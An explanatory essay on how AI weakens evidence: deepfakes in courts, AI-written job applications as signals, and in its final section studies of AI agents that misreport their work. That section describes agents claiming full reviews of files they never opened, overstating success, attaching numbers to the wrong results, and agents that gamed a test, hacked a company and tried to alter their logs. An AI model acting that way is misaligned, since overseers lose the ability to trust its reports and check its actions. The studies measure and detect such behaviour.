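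The survey measured how often litigants alleged deepfakes, which may differ greatly from how often they used them, because it would have counted unfounded accusations and missed fakes that nobody questioned. The response rate was 45%, and the researchers could identify only four of the cases. One was about a zoomed-in clip and did not involve AI fabrication. Another was *Hernandez*. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* infers from that case that the most consequential fabrications may never reach the docket. Erica Yew, a California judge, also believes that AI-made evidence is more common than public reports suggest, and knows of no central place where courts can report it.

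### Perfect fakes and cross-examination

Some scholars think courts can cope even if nobody can detect a fake. In *Deepest Fakes*, an article in the George Washington Law Review, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) criticise earlier proposals for assuming that every fake has a hidden flaw. They imagine "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and are identical to genuine recordings.

Diamantis and colleagues argue that convincing AI-made recordings would pose no new kind of problem, because courts have long had to handle evidence that is easy to falsify. Witnesses can lie, and paintings can show things that never happened. Courts don't take such evidence at face value. Each side can question the other's witnesses and present evidence about where an item came from. Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to use this context to judge recordings too, and to get better at it with experience.

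The law professor Edward Cheng likewise argues that no new rule is needed. If fakes become free and undetectable, he expects people to trust a recording only as much as they trust its source, such as the witness who presents it. Capra replies that jurors would be deceived for a long time before they adjusted, and that Rule 901(c) could protect them in the meantime.

A recording is most like testimony when a person vouches for it. If a tenant offers a voicemail as evidence, the landlord's lawyer can ask her when she received it, then check whether the phone company has a record of the call. If she lies under oath, she can be prosecuted. When a video comes from an unknown sender, the lawyer has nobody to question about how it was made.

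Legal experience doesn't make up for missing context. In the experiment described by Legal Theory Blog, judges and lawyers were no better than other participants at telling genuine items from fakes. This doesn't refute Diamantis and colleagues, because the participants couldn't cross-examine anyone about where an item came from. But a lawyer who doesn't suspect that a recording is fake has little reason to investigate its origin.

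A more serious objection is that many legal decisions involve no cross-examination. A federal grand jury decides whether to indict after hearing only the prosecution's side, so the innocent person in *Hernandez* could not have challenged the informant's material at that stage. Well over 90% of federal convictions follow a guilty plea. A defendant who expects a jury to believe a false video may accept a plea deal rather than risk a much longer sentence.

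Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, says his wife could clone his voice, make a recording in which he appeared to threaten her and use it to ask a court for a restraining order. He believes the judge would sign the order "every single time". American courts can grant temporary restraining orders before hearing from the accused, who might have to leave home in the meantime.

A hearing also helps only if somebody has the resources to investigate. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, the judge noticed that a supposed witness in a video spoke in a monotone and that her mouth didn't match her words. The metadata of one of the plaintiffs' videos listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but their account required features found only on an iPhone 15 or later. The judge dismissed the case as a punishment. She suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that the court lacked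 the time, funding and expertise to examine them. Capra describes the video as apparently "one of the worst deepfakes ever", so catching it is weak evidence of how courts would handle a good one.

### Stalled American rules and Canadian guidance

The committee decided in May 2026 not to amend Rule 901 for the time being, because few courts had dealt with deepfakes. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, writes that it will keep a draft of Rule 901(c) ready in case the rule is needed. The committee also held back the revised Rule 707 for further study. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) notes that this leaves federal lawyers without uniform guidance. Even a finished draft would take years to become law. Capra had calculated that if the committee approved Rule 901(c) for public comment in May, the rule could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest.

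The committee planned to consult technology experts at its next meeting, scheduled for October (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* describes the meeting as a chance to decide whether the two rules are needed and how to make them workable for litigants and companies.

OpenAI and Meta warned the judiciary that month that deepfakes are hard to identify, according to IBTimes UK. Epoch Times' *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks further technical progress may still not produce a scientific method for catching every fake. If so, courts cannot wait for better detectors and will have to rely more on a recording's history. But by early November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the rulemaking project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck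 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles included the burden on litigators and disagreement about how to define AI.

The Canadian Judicial Council has issued guidance for judges instead of proposing a new rule. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the guidance is not binding and applies existing principles, including authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination. Under the guidance, judges should decide a claim of fabrication on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it merely because deepfakes exist nor dismissing it out of hand. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 case in which an Ontario court acknowledged that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

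An unsupported claim like the one in *Medow* would also fail under the American draft. If the defendant had some evidence of fabrication, the draft would require the prosecution to convince the judge that the footage was probably authentic, while the Canadian guidance creates no new burden of proof. The Canadian approach is easier to introduce and revise, but it gives less protection to a defendant whose jury might believe a good fake. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect more deepfakes and more accusations that genuine evidence is fake.

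## Costly signals after writing became cheap

A court can question a witness under oath or order a bank to produce its ledger. An employer with 100 applications for one job can't investigate every applicant that way, and no register lists who would do the work well. Employers have therefore relied partly on signs of effort, such as the time an applicant spends writing a letter about that particular job. AI can weaken this evidence even when nothing is forged. A letter drafted by a chatbot may be authentic and accurate, but the employer can no longer infer that the applicant spent much time on it.

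### Spence's two groups of workers

The standard theory of costly signals comes from economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer learns how productive a worker is only after hiring them. Before that, the employer must rely on what Spence calls indices, which applicants cannot change (their age, for example), and signals, which they can change at some cost. His main example of a signal is education.

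Suppose weaker workers produce 1 unit of value and stronger workers produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. Reaching education level y takes time, effort and money worth y for weaker workers, but only y/2 for stronger workers, who find it easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

- A weaker worker gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, which means that y* is above 1.
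- A stronger worker studies up to the required level if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means that y* is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If the requirement is 1.5, a weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, while a stronger worker spends only 0.75. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive and has no reason to drop the requirement, even though their education taught them nothing useful.

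The general condition for a signal to separate two types of sender is:

cost to the good type < reward < cost to the bad type

If the signal costs both types the same, they make the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it.

### Zahavi's handicap principle and its correction

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea in 1975, later known as the handicap principle, to explain features such as the peacock's tail. In his words, "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He argued that a showy tail makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one demonstrates his quality.

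In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) argue that biologists accepted this idea by mistake. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve if each increase in the signal costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen said the model vindicated Zahavi, and most biologists agreed. But the males in the model don't waste anything, because each puts only as much into his display as benefits him, given his condition.

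Penn and Számadó add that a signal's honesty depends on how much a cheat would have to pay, and that the cost honest senders actually pay is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep it honest. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) also argue that the cost to cheats is what matters in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. For example, an expensive suit is poor evidence of a financial adviser's honesty because it costs a swindler the same as an honest adviser. A promise to refund any client whose money goes missing is better evidence because it could ruin a swindler, though it costs an honest adviser almost nothing.

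### The letter that took an hour

Suppose a tailored letter takes an able applicant one hour, because they already understand the work, and a weak applicant four hours. Either would spend up to two hours to get an interview. Only the able applicants write, so the employer can invite everyone who sends a letter.

| Situation | Cost to an able applicant | Cost to a weak applicant | Value of an interview | Who writes |
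|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 hours | Able applicants |
| No AI, very attractive job | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 hours | Everyone |
| AI writes the letter | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 hours | Everyone |
| AI makes each applicant 80 times faster | 45 seconds | 3 minutes | 2 hours | Everyone |

If 20 of 100 applicants are able, an employer before AI would have received letters from only those 20. With AI, all 100 send letters, and 20 chosen at random would include, on average, only four able applicants. The letters may be better than ever, but able and weak applicants are equally likely to send them, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

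In the last row, a weak applicant still needs four times as long as an able one, but the difference no longer matters because an interview is worth far more to either of them than the time they spend. The employer could bring that time back up to its original level by asking each applicant for 80 letters, but somebody would have to read them. Asking for more letters would also fail if AI lets everyone write them equally fast.

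Real letters were always an imperfect signal, since some able people don't bother to write one and some weak people persevere. We need data to determine how much information they carried and how much of it AI has removed.

### What a tailored application was worth on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them. ChatGPT came out roughly midway through, in November 2022, and the website added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

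Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, based on criteria such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job and their application.

Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) improved the worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149. By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85, or 42% less. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each additional point had fallen by almost two-thirds.

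Tailoring had been informative even though workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing their proposal. When the same worker spent longer, the tailoring score tended to be higher, and hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After language models arrived, the scores no longer predicted good ratings. Proposals from the website's AI tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI tool's proposals, the ones workers spent longest on scored lowest.

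After applicants began using AI to write proposals, employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but tailoring no longer predicted who would do the job well.

This comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused the whole decline. Applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and employers may have started outsourcing different work. The ratings cover only people who were hired, and the later sample includes just 1,659 of them.

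### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market to isolate the effect of losing the signal. They estimated each worker's ability and costs from the prices and effort in the data, then simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information and nothing else changed. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

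Able workers lose so much partly because they tend to be more expensive. Without informative proposals, employers give more weight to price, and able workers can't always match the lowest bids. A worker's visible profile, including their reputation on the website, is a poor substitute for an informative proposal because it accounts for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers with high costs suffer most, winning 24% fewer jobs.

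Employers end up about as well off as before, because paying about 5% less offsets hiring weaker workers. Workers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market, even counting the effort they save on writing.

These results are simulated, and nobody has observed employers making such choices. The simulation assumes that proposals lose all their value, although in the 2024 data they still had more than half of it. It also leaves out any new tests employers might introduce. But it separates the loss of the signal from AI's other effects on the market, which a comparison of real hires before and after ChatGPT cannot do.

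### Callbacks after the AI Bid Writer

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at the launch of the website's AI Bid Writer tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Its simpler measure of tailoring counts the words that a letter shares with the job post and gives more weight to unusual ones.

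After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters also lost part of the benefit of tailoring, much as honest speakers suffer when listeners become suspicious of every recording.

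The link with callbacks fell by 51% for employers who had hired on the website in the months before the launch, compared with 29% for other employers. The experienced employers may have noticed the change because they remembered what applications used to look like.

Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare them with workers who lacked access. Changes that affected everyone, such as a seasonal dip in demand, should appear in both groups. The comparison is good evidence that the tool made letters more tailored. Workers with access also received about 5% more callbacks, but that result failed the researchers' robustness checks, and they call it only suggestive.

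The evidence for the 52% figure is weaker, because it compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no market without the tool as a comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, which may account for some of the change. Still, the link weakened in the first month after the launch and stayed weak, so the tool is a likely cause.

Cui and colleagues found no change in winning bids or in the shares of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. The unchanged shares don't contradict the simulation, which predicts that employers would fill almost as many jobs as before but with different people. The simulation also predicts a fall in pay, which should have been easier to see. It may not have appeared because tailoring still had some value, or because five months was too short for prices to adjust.

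The two papers largely agree, but both use data from Freelancer.com over overlapping periods, so together they are weaker evidence than two studies of separate markets would be. The site is also unusual in showing employers a detailed work history for each applicant, which school-leavers applying for a first job don't have.

### The Tilburg experiments

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment with 137 students at two Dutch universities who were looking for full-time jobs. In spring 2024, the students wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers randomly assigned them to write with or without ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

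ChatGPT improved the letters by 0.22 standard deviations, though the evidence is fairly weak (significant only at the 10% level). The weakest letters gained most. Students with ChatGPT made 39% fewer language errors but used longer words, which made their letters harder to read. The letters improved mainly in their opening and closing paragraphs. Recruiters cared more about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job, and ChatGPT did not significantly improve either.

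The recruiters were not significantly more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. Random assignment makes this a fairer test than comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. But the sample of 137 was small, and the results are compatible with anything from a 27% fall to a 124% rise in the odds of a higher interview rating, so they don't show that ChatGPT made no difference. The recruiters also had no real vacancy to fill and only rated how likely they would be to invite each student. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far behind the chatbots of late 2026, and newer models might also improve the personal parts of a letter.

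In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged letters from the first. When asked which ones ChatGPT had helped write, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told them which letters those were, the recruiters became more willing to interview people who had written strong letters without help, but they did not mark down the letters ChatGPT had helped with.

So recruiters still value a good letter if they know a person wrote it, but outside an experiment they rarely know. Almost half of these recruiters wanted applicants to disclose their use of AI. That would not help much, because anyone can write "I did not use AI" and the recruiter can't check it. The result for strong letters also depends on only four letters, two from each group, and recruiters preferred the two human ones even when nobody had mentioned AI.

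### Deposits and fees

AI reduced the time needed to write a letter, but it does not reduce a cost in money. Suppose an online marketplace requires a €1,000 deposit from new sellers and keeps it if a seller takes a payment and sends nothing. A fraudster expects to take €300 before being stopped, and the marketplace catches 80% of frauds. The fraudster would lose €800 on average to gain €300. If the marketplace wrongly keeps the deposits of 1 in 100 honest sellers, an honest seller expects to lose only €10. The deposit illustrates Penn and Számadó's point because it deters cheats but costs honest sellers very little.

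A non-refundable €800 fee would deter the same fraudster, but every honest seller would have to pay it too. The fee separates honest sellers from fraudsters only because honest sellers stay in business long enough to earn it back.

Even a rich fraudster loses money by giving up €800 to make €300. Wealth matters because it allows larger frauds. Someone who can take €5,000 before the first complaint will give up a €1,000 deposit. The deposit therefore has to grow with the amount the sender could steal, which makes it impractical for a transfer as large as Fideuram's €95 million.

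Deposits also depend on other evidence, because somebody has to decide later whether the seller cheated. If sellers can fool the marketplace with forged photographs of delivered parcels, the marketplace may catch only 20% of frauds instead of 80%. The expected loss then falls to €200, and the fraud becomes profitable again. An AI agent with its own budget could also post a deposit, but whoever supplied the money would bear the loss.

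### Reputation and bought reviews

A good reputation works like a deposit that a seller has built up over years. A seller whose ten years of good reviews bring in an extra €5,000 a year would be foolish to risk them for a single fraud worth €2,000. Losing that reputation is a weaker threat to a seller who is about to retire or plans to sell the account to a stranger.

Spence argued that the cost of signalling substitutes for a reputation for honesty among people who are in the market too rarely to build one. When AI makes their signals easy to produce, they lose this substitute, while established sellers still have their reputations.

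Employers on Freelancer.com did rely more on reputation. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of a reputation score one standard deviation higher rose from $27.96 to $46.24. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger. Reputation also still predicted five-star ratings after tailoring no longer did. This shift is hard on workers who have not yet been hired on the site, whose share of applications rose from 13% to 21% after ChatGPT's release.

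But a reputation is only as reliable as the reviews behind it. A fraudster who can buy 100 reviews for €5 each spends €500 and can recover it with one €2,000 fraud. AI can write each review in a different style, so their wording is as weak a signal as that of a cover letter.

A website can accept reviews only from customers who have paid for a job. A fraudster who wants 100 fake reviews then has to stage 100 sales with accomplices, but the group loses only the website's commission. If each sale is €100 and the commission is 10%, they lose €1,000 in total, which is less than the fraud brings in. Reviews are better evidence if they are spread over several years and come from customers who have also dealt with many other sellers, because a forger would have to start early and control far more accounts. Such reviews may be enough to protect a €2,000 purchase, but not one worth €2 million.

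### Legal liability

People can also make a statement more credible by agreeing to face a penalty if it proves false. A surveyor who signs a report on a house can be sued for negligence, so a buyer has more reason to trust the report than an unsigned one with the same wording. AI can draft either report, but it does not reduce the damages the surveyor would owe.

A fraudster abroad may be out of a court's reach, and one who operates through a company with no assets can let the company go bankrupt. A rich fraudster can treat damages as a business expense. If a false statement earns €100,000 and leads to damages of €500,000 one time in ten, the average penalty is only €50,000. Prison is harder to treat as an expense, but to secure a prison sentence, prosecutors must prove that the false statement was deliberate.

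More severe liability does not always make a signed report more informative. Suppose a careful surveyor misses a serious defect in one house out of 50, and each missed defect costs the buyer €50,000. If surveyors had to pay for every mistake, the careful surveyor would expect to lose €1,000 per report. If the fee were €600, the surveyor would stop signing reports. Liability only for carelessness avoids this problem, because a careful surveyor rarely has to pay.

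The statement must also be specific enough to be false. A supplier who writes that a machine is "of excellent quality" risks little, but one who guarantees that it will run for 10,000 hours has made a promise the buyer can enforce.

### Physical effort and scarce attention

Physical tasks still take effort too, but unless the recipient can watch, as in an in-person interview, someone other than the sender may have done them. A rich fraudster can pay someone to deliver flowers or write letters by hand, just as the remote IT workers paid stand-ins to take their drug tests.

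Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire more people for short trials and judge them on their work instead of their applications. A trial separates strong workers from weak ones if the weak ones do badly and lose their chance of a longer contract. A remote trial is less reliable, because a weak worker may hand the tasks to an AI system or a friend. That matters less if the worker can use the same help on the job.

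Limiting how many applications workers can send can also make each one a signal of interest. Freelancer.com lets workers with free accounts apply for six jobs a month. A worker who uses one of the six gives up the chance to apply elsewhere, which suggests real interest in that job. AI can write letters instantly, but it doesn't raise the limit. An application doesn't signal ability, though, because weak and able workers have the same allowance.

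Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why the number of applications did not jump when the AI tool appeared. But the limits are not strict. A worker can apply for 100 jobs for $8.95 a month, and a fraudster can open several accounts. In markets with no limit, employers may have to read far more applications. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* describes firms that already sort through 250 or more candidates for a job.

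Months of friendly messages are now very weak evidence that the sender cares about the recipient. Writing to someone every day for three months used to take time that a stranger could have spent on other people, but a fraudster with AI agents can keep up thousands of such conversations at once.

### Who can afford to send a signal

Signals that cost money can exclude people who are honest and able but poor. Suppose an employer charges €50 to apply, and every applicant would put in up to two hours of effort to get an interview. Paying €50 may be as hard as half an hour's effort for a rich but weak applicant and as hard as five hours' effort for a poor but able one. Only the rich applicant pays, so the fee selects for wealth instead of ability, which is unfair and gives the employer worse information.

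The employer may never discover the mistake. Spence points out that if some people rationally stay out of a market, employers get no evidence about them, so false beliefs about a group can last indefinitely. An employer who thinks that people who can't pay are bad workers will never hire one, and so will never find out otherwise.

Making the fee refundable helps, but a poor applicant still has to find €50 and wait to get it back. The employer could set the deposit according to income, but applicants would then need proof of income, which can also be forged. A school or charity could pay the deposit for applicants it knows. This would give it a reason to choose them carefully, but people without such connections would remain excluded. Giving everyone the same small number of applications would cost them no money, but the limit works only if nobody can open a second account or buy a larger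 allowance.

Defenders of costly signals can also reply that signals that cost no money were never equally available. A tailored letter was harder to write for someone with two jobs or little writing practice. In both the Dutch experiment and Cui and colleagues' study, AI helped the weakest writers most, which benefits anyone whose writing is worse than their work. On Freelancer.com, however, employers had been paying extra for evidence that the worker understood the job, not for correct English or a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, that evidence predicted good work.

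Losing a signal can be good for everyone, as in Spence's own example. If half the workers are weak and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, weaker workers earn 1. Stronger workers earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so they also end up with less than 1.5. The example assumes that education teaches nothing and that it doesn't matter who does which job. For surgeons or pilots, where it does matter, hiring the wrong person could do far more harm than the expense of signalling.

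## How often AI agents misreport their own work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a file reader or a command line. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to check 240 mathematical proofs before publication. Two hours later, the agent reports in a one-page summary that it read every proof and found no mistakes. The engineer delegated the job to save time, so checking all the proofs personally would defeat the purpose.

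The engineer knows that the agent wrote the summary, but has only the agent's word that it is true. The agent also wrote the notes on each proof and the checklist of finished ones. If it skipped half the proofs, the notes and checklist may well contain the same false account, so they add little evidence, much like the emails that backed up the cloned voice in the Fideuram fraud. The agent need not intend to deceive. A human assistant who skims the last fifty proofs and sincerely believes they read them properly misleads the engineer as much as one who lies.

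### Error, overclaiming and deception

If an AI agent reads a proof and misses a mistake in it, its summary will contain an error. The log of the files it opened and the commands it ran will still match its account of its work, so somebody has to check the proof itself to find the mistake.

Overclaiming means reporting work, checks or results that the agent's own records do not support. An engineer can detect it from the log without knowing any mathematics. For example, if an agent says it read a proof but the log contains no text from that proof, the claim is false even if the proof is correct.

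To establish deliberate deception, the engineer would need evidence of the agent's intent, such as written reasoning about how to hide a gap, or a false account that appears only when the agent expects nobody to check. Tampering with the log would be even stronger evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs and tried out ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

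When an agent did open the file, it can be hard to tell error from overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step without the mistake and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. The log cannot show whether this happened, because it records what text the model received but not how carefully the model examined it.

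### Reviews of files the agents never opened

In their main experiment, Smyth and colleagues avoided that difficulty by checking only whether the agent opened the files. They set five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each, such as vetting 240 proofs, auditing the security of a billing service and deciding whether a payments program was ready for release. Each of the eight commercial models could take in all of a task's files at once. Those models ran in their makers' own software, and four models with public weights ran in Anthropic's. In neutral instructions, the researchers asked each agent to describe the scope of its review.

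The test for false claims is mostly mechanical. The researchers listed every line that occurs in only one file. A file counted as touched once a tool had shown the agent one of these lines, so an agent got credit for a whole file after seeing a single line. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, admitted the gap or not mentioned it. The model judged every incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict each time in 91% of cases.

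Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. The last three columns of the table divide those incomplete reviews by type. Each row covers 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which covers 40 because the model refused the three code tasks.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
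| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
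| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

In these tasks, a claim of a full review was weak evidence that the agent had touched every file. Agents made the claim in 53% of incomplete reviews. Even if they had also made it in every complete review, it would have been only 1.9 times as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.53). In that case, 366 claims would have been true and 409 false.

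The researchers had also planted between one and four serious defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Some of that gap may exist because false claims were more common on tasks with harder-to-spot defects. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had at least warned their readers.

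Six of the models repeated the tasks and were told either to share the work among helper agents or to do it alone. With helpers, they completed more reviews, and the share of all reviews that misled the reader, by a false claim or by omission, fell from 46% to 31%. But when a review was incomplete, the agent misled the reader 94% of the time with helpers, compared with 81% when working alone. An overseer who requires helpers therefore gets fewer misleading reports overall, but can't expect the agent to mention what the helpers left out.

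The researchers counted every run, so these figures are true rates, but only for five demanding tasks. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates may not apply to smaller jobs, such as editing one short file, where an agent has far less to skip.

### Reports on everyday programming

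In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work, using conversations between software developers and coding agents on public projects. They began with cases in which a developer challenged a claim in the agent's report and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could compare 339 of these claims with the agent's records.

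Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the claims. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place, so the developer's request was not fulfilled. Another was asked to put a dropdown menu on a web page. It updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still used plain text boxes. In smaller groups of claims, agents misreported an observation (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%) or credited real work or results to the wrong source, file or version (8.3%). In one case of the last kind, an agent called a new version of a service "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. A few claims belong to more than one group.

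Every case in the collection came from a developer's complaint, so these percentages describe a pattern among false claims and cannot show how often agents make them. Overstated success may also be over-represented, because a developer who runs the program soon sees that it still fails, but may never discover that an agent gave the wrong reason for a fault it did fix.

In a separate random sample that Yang and colleagues drew to estimate frequency, 162 of 435 work reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The rate was lower for individual claims, since one such claim is enough to count a whole report. The published accuracy figures for a detector they tested on these reports imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were contradicted or unsupported.

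This is the best available rate for everyday work, but the developers in the sample were early adopters who had agreed to share their logs, and sessions they abandoned may be missing. The researchers say the rate describes their sample and is not an estimate for all coding agents.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing a user who had given it a task. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent misreported its own actions, the fourth most common of 23 kinds of complaint. The most common, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress.

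The 10.3% is a share of complaints, and people choose what to complain about. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how many of them had experienced a failure and how often Reddit users complained about it. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and users can't complain about a failure they never discover, such as an agent skipping a file.

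### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Agents also write research papers, and their readers may never see the files behind the numbers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 135 papers from a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. The benchmark's AI judge passed only 21 of the papers for integrity. When it checked a paper against its code, it found a mismatch 52% of the time, but only 1% of its checks for results typed directly into the code found any. In a typical failure, a paper claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

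To find out where unsupported numbers came from, the researchers checked 211 reported results from a sample of the papers by hand. They traced 158 to the right experiment. Of the other 53, they found 47 in the agent's files under a different experiment, measure or run, and could not find six. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way. In one paper, the agent credited its new method with the accuracy of the older method it was supposed to beat. In others, an agent reported a measure of spread as an average, or the result of one run as the average of three.

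Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers and seldom report numbers with no source, but their control test weakens that conclusion. They changed the last digits of reported numbers to make values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered values appeared somewhere in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually appear there too, about as often as the unsupported numbers did. Cases with a recognisable mix-up, such as the older method's accuracy, are better evidence of misattribution than the overall count. Finding a number in the files is almost no evidence that the paper uses it correctly.

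The sample was chosen to include many numbers that an automatic checker had already matched to a source, so 158 out of 211 can't be used as an overall rate. After adjustment for this, about 69% of the numbers in the final group of papers were traceable. The 21 passes also depend on the choice of judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had written some of the papers itself and received the best marks. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 of the papers, it passed 12, compared with the six GPT-6 Astra had passed, but it also ranked the papers by OpenAI's models highest.

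### Why a polished report is weak evidence

Two of the agents that reviewed the payments program for Smyth and colleagues described their work in almost the same words. Claude Opus 5 reported reading "all 221 modules / ~11.5k lines" and added that this was "not a sample", but it had left 46 files unopened. Claude Fable 5 correctly reported covering "all 221 files (~11.5k lines)". Both gave the right totals, which an agent can get from a list of files without reading any of them.

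Accurate details can still mislead. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling a file turns it into a form the computer can run, and the agent doesn't have to read the file to do that. Passing tests can also mislead, as the developer with 225 of them discovered. A neat table of results can contain numbers from the wrong experiment.

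A polished report doesn't show that an agent did the work, because a confident tone, a list of the folders covered and a table of findings take the same few words either way. Opening all 240 proofs meant taking in about 380,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while claiming to have done so took one sentence. Tailored job applications, by contrast, were once informative because weak candidates found them harder to produce.

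Training may encourage false claims. Developers reward models for answers that graders rate highly, so if a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have finished. OpenAI said that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues suggest this kind of reward as one possible cause of their results but did not test it. Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always finished them, so training never distinguished between doing the work and reporting it done.

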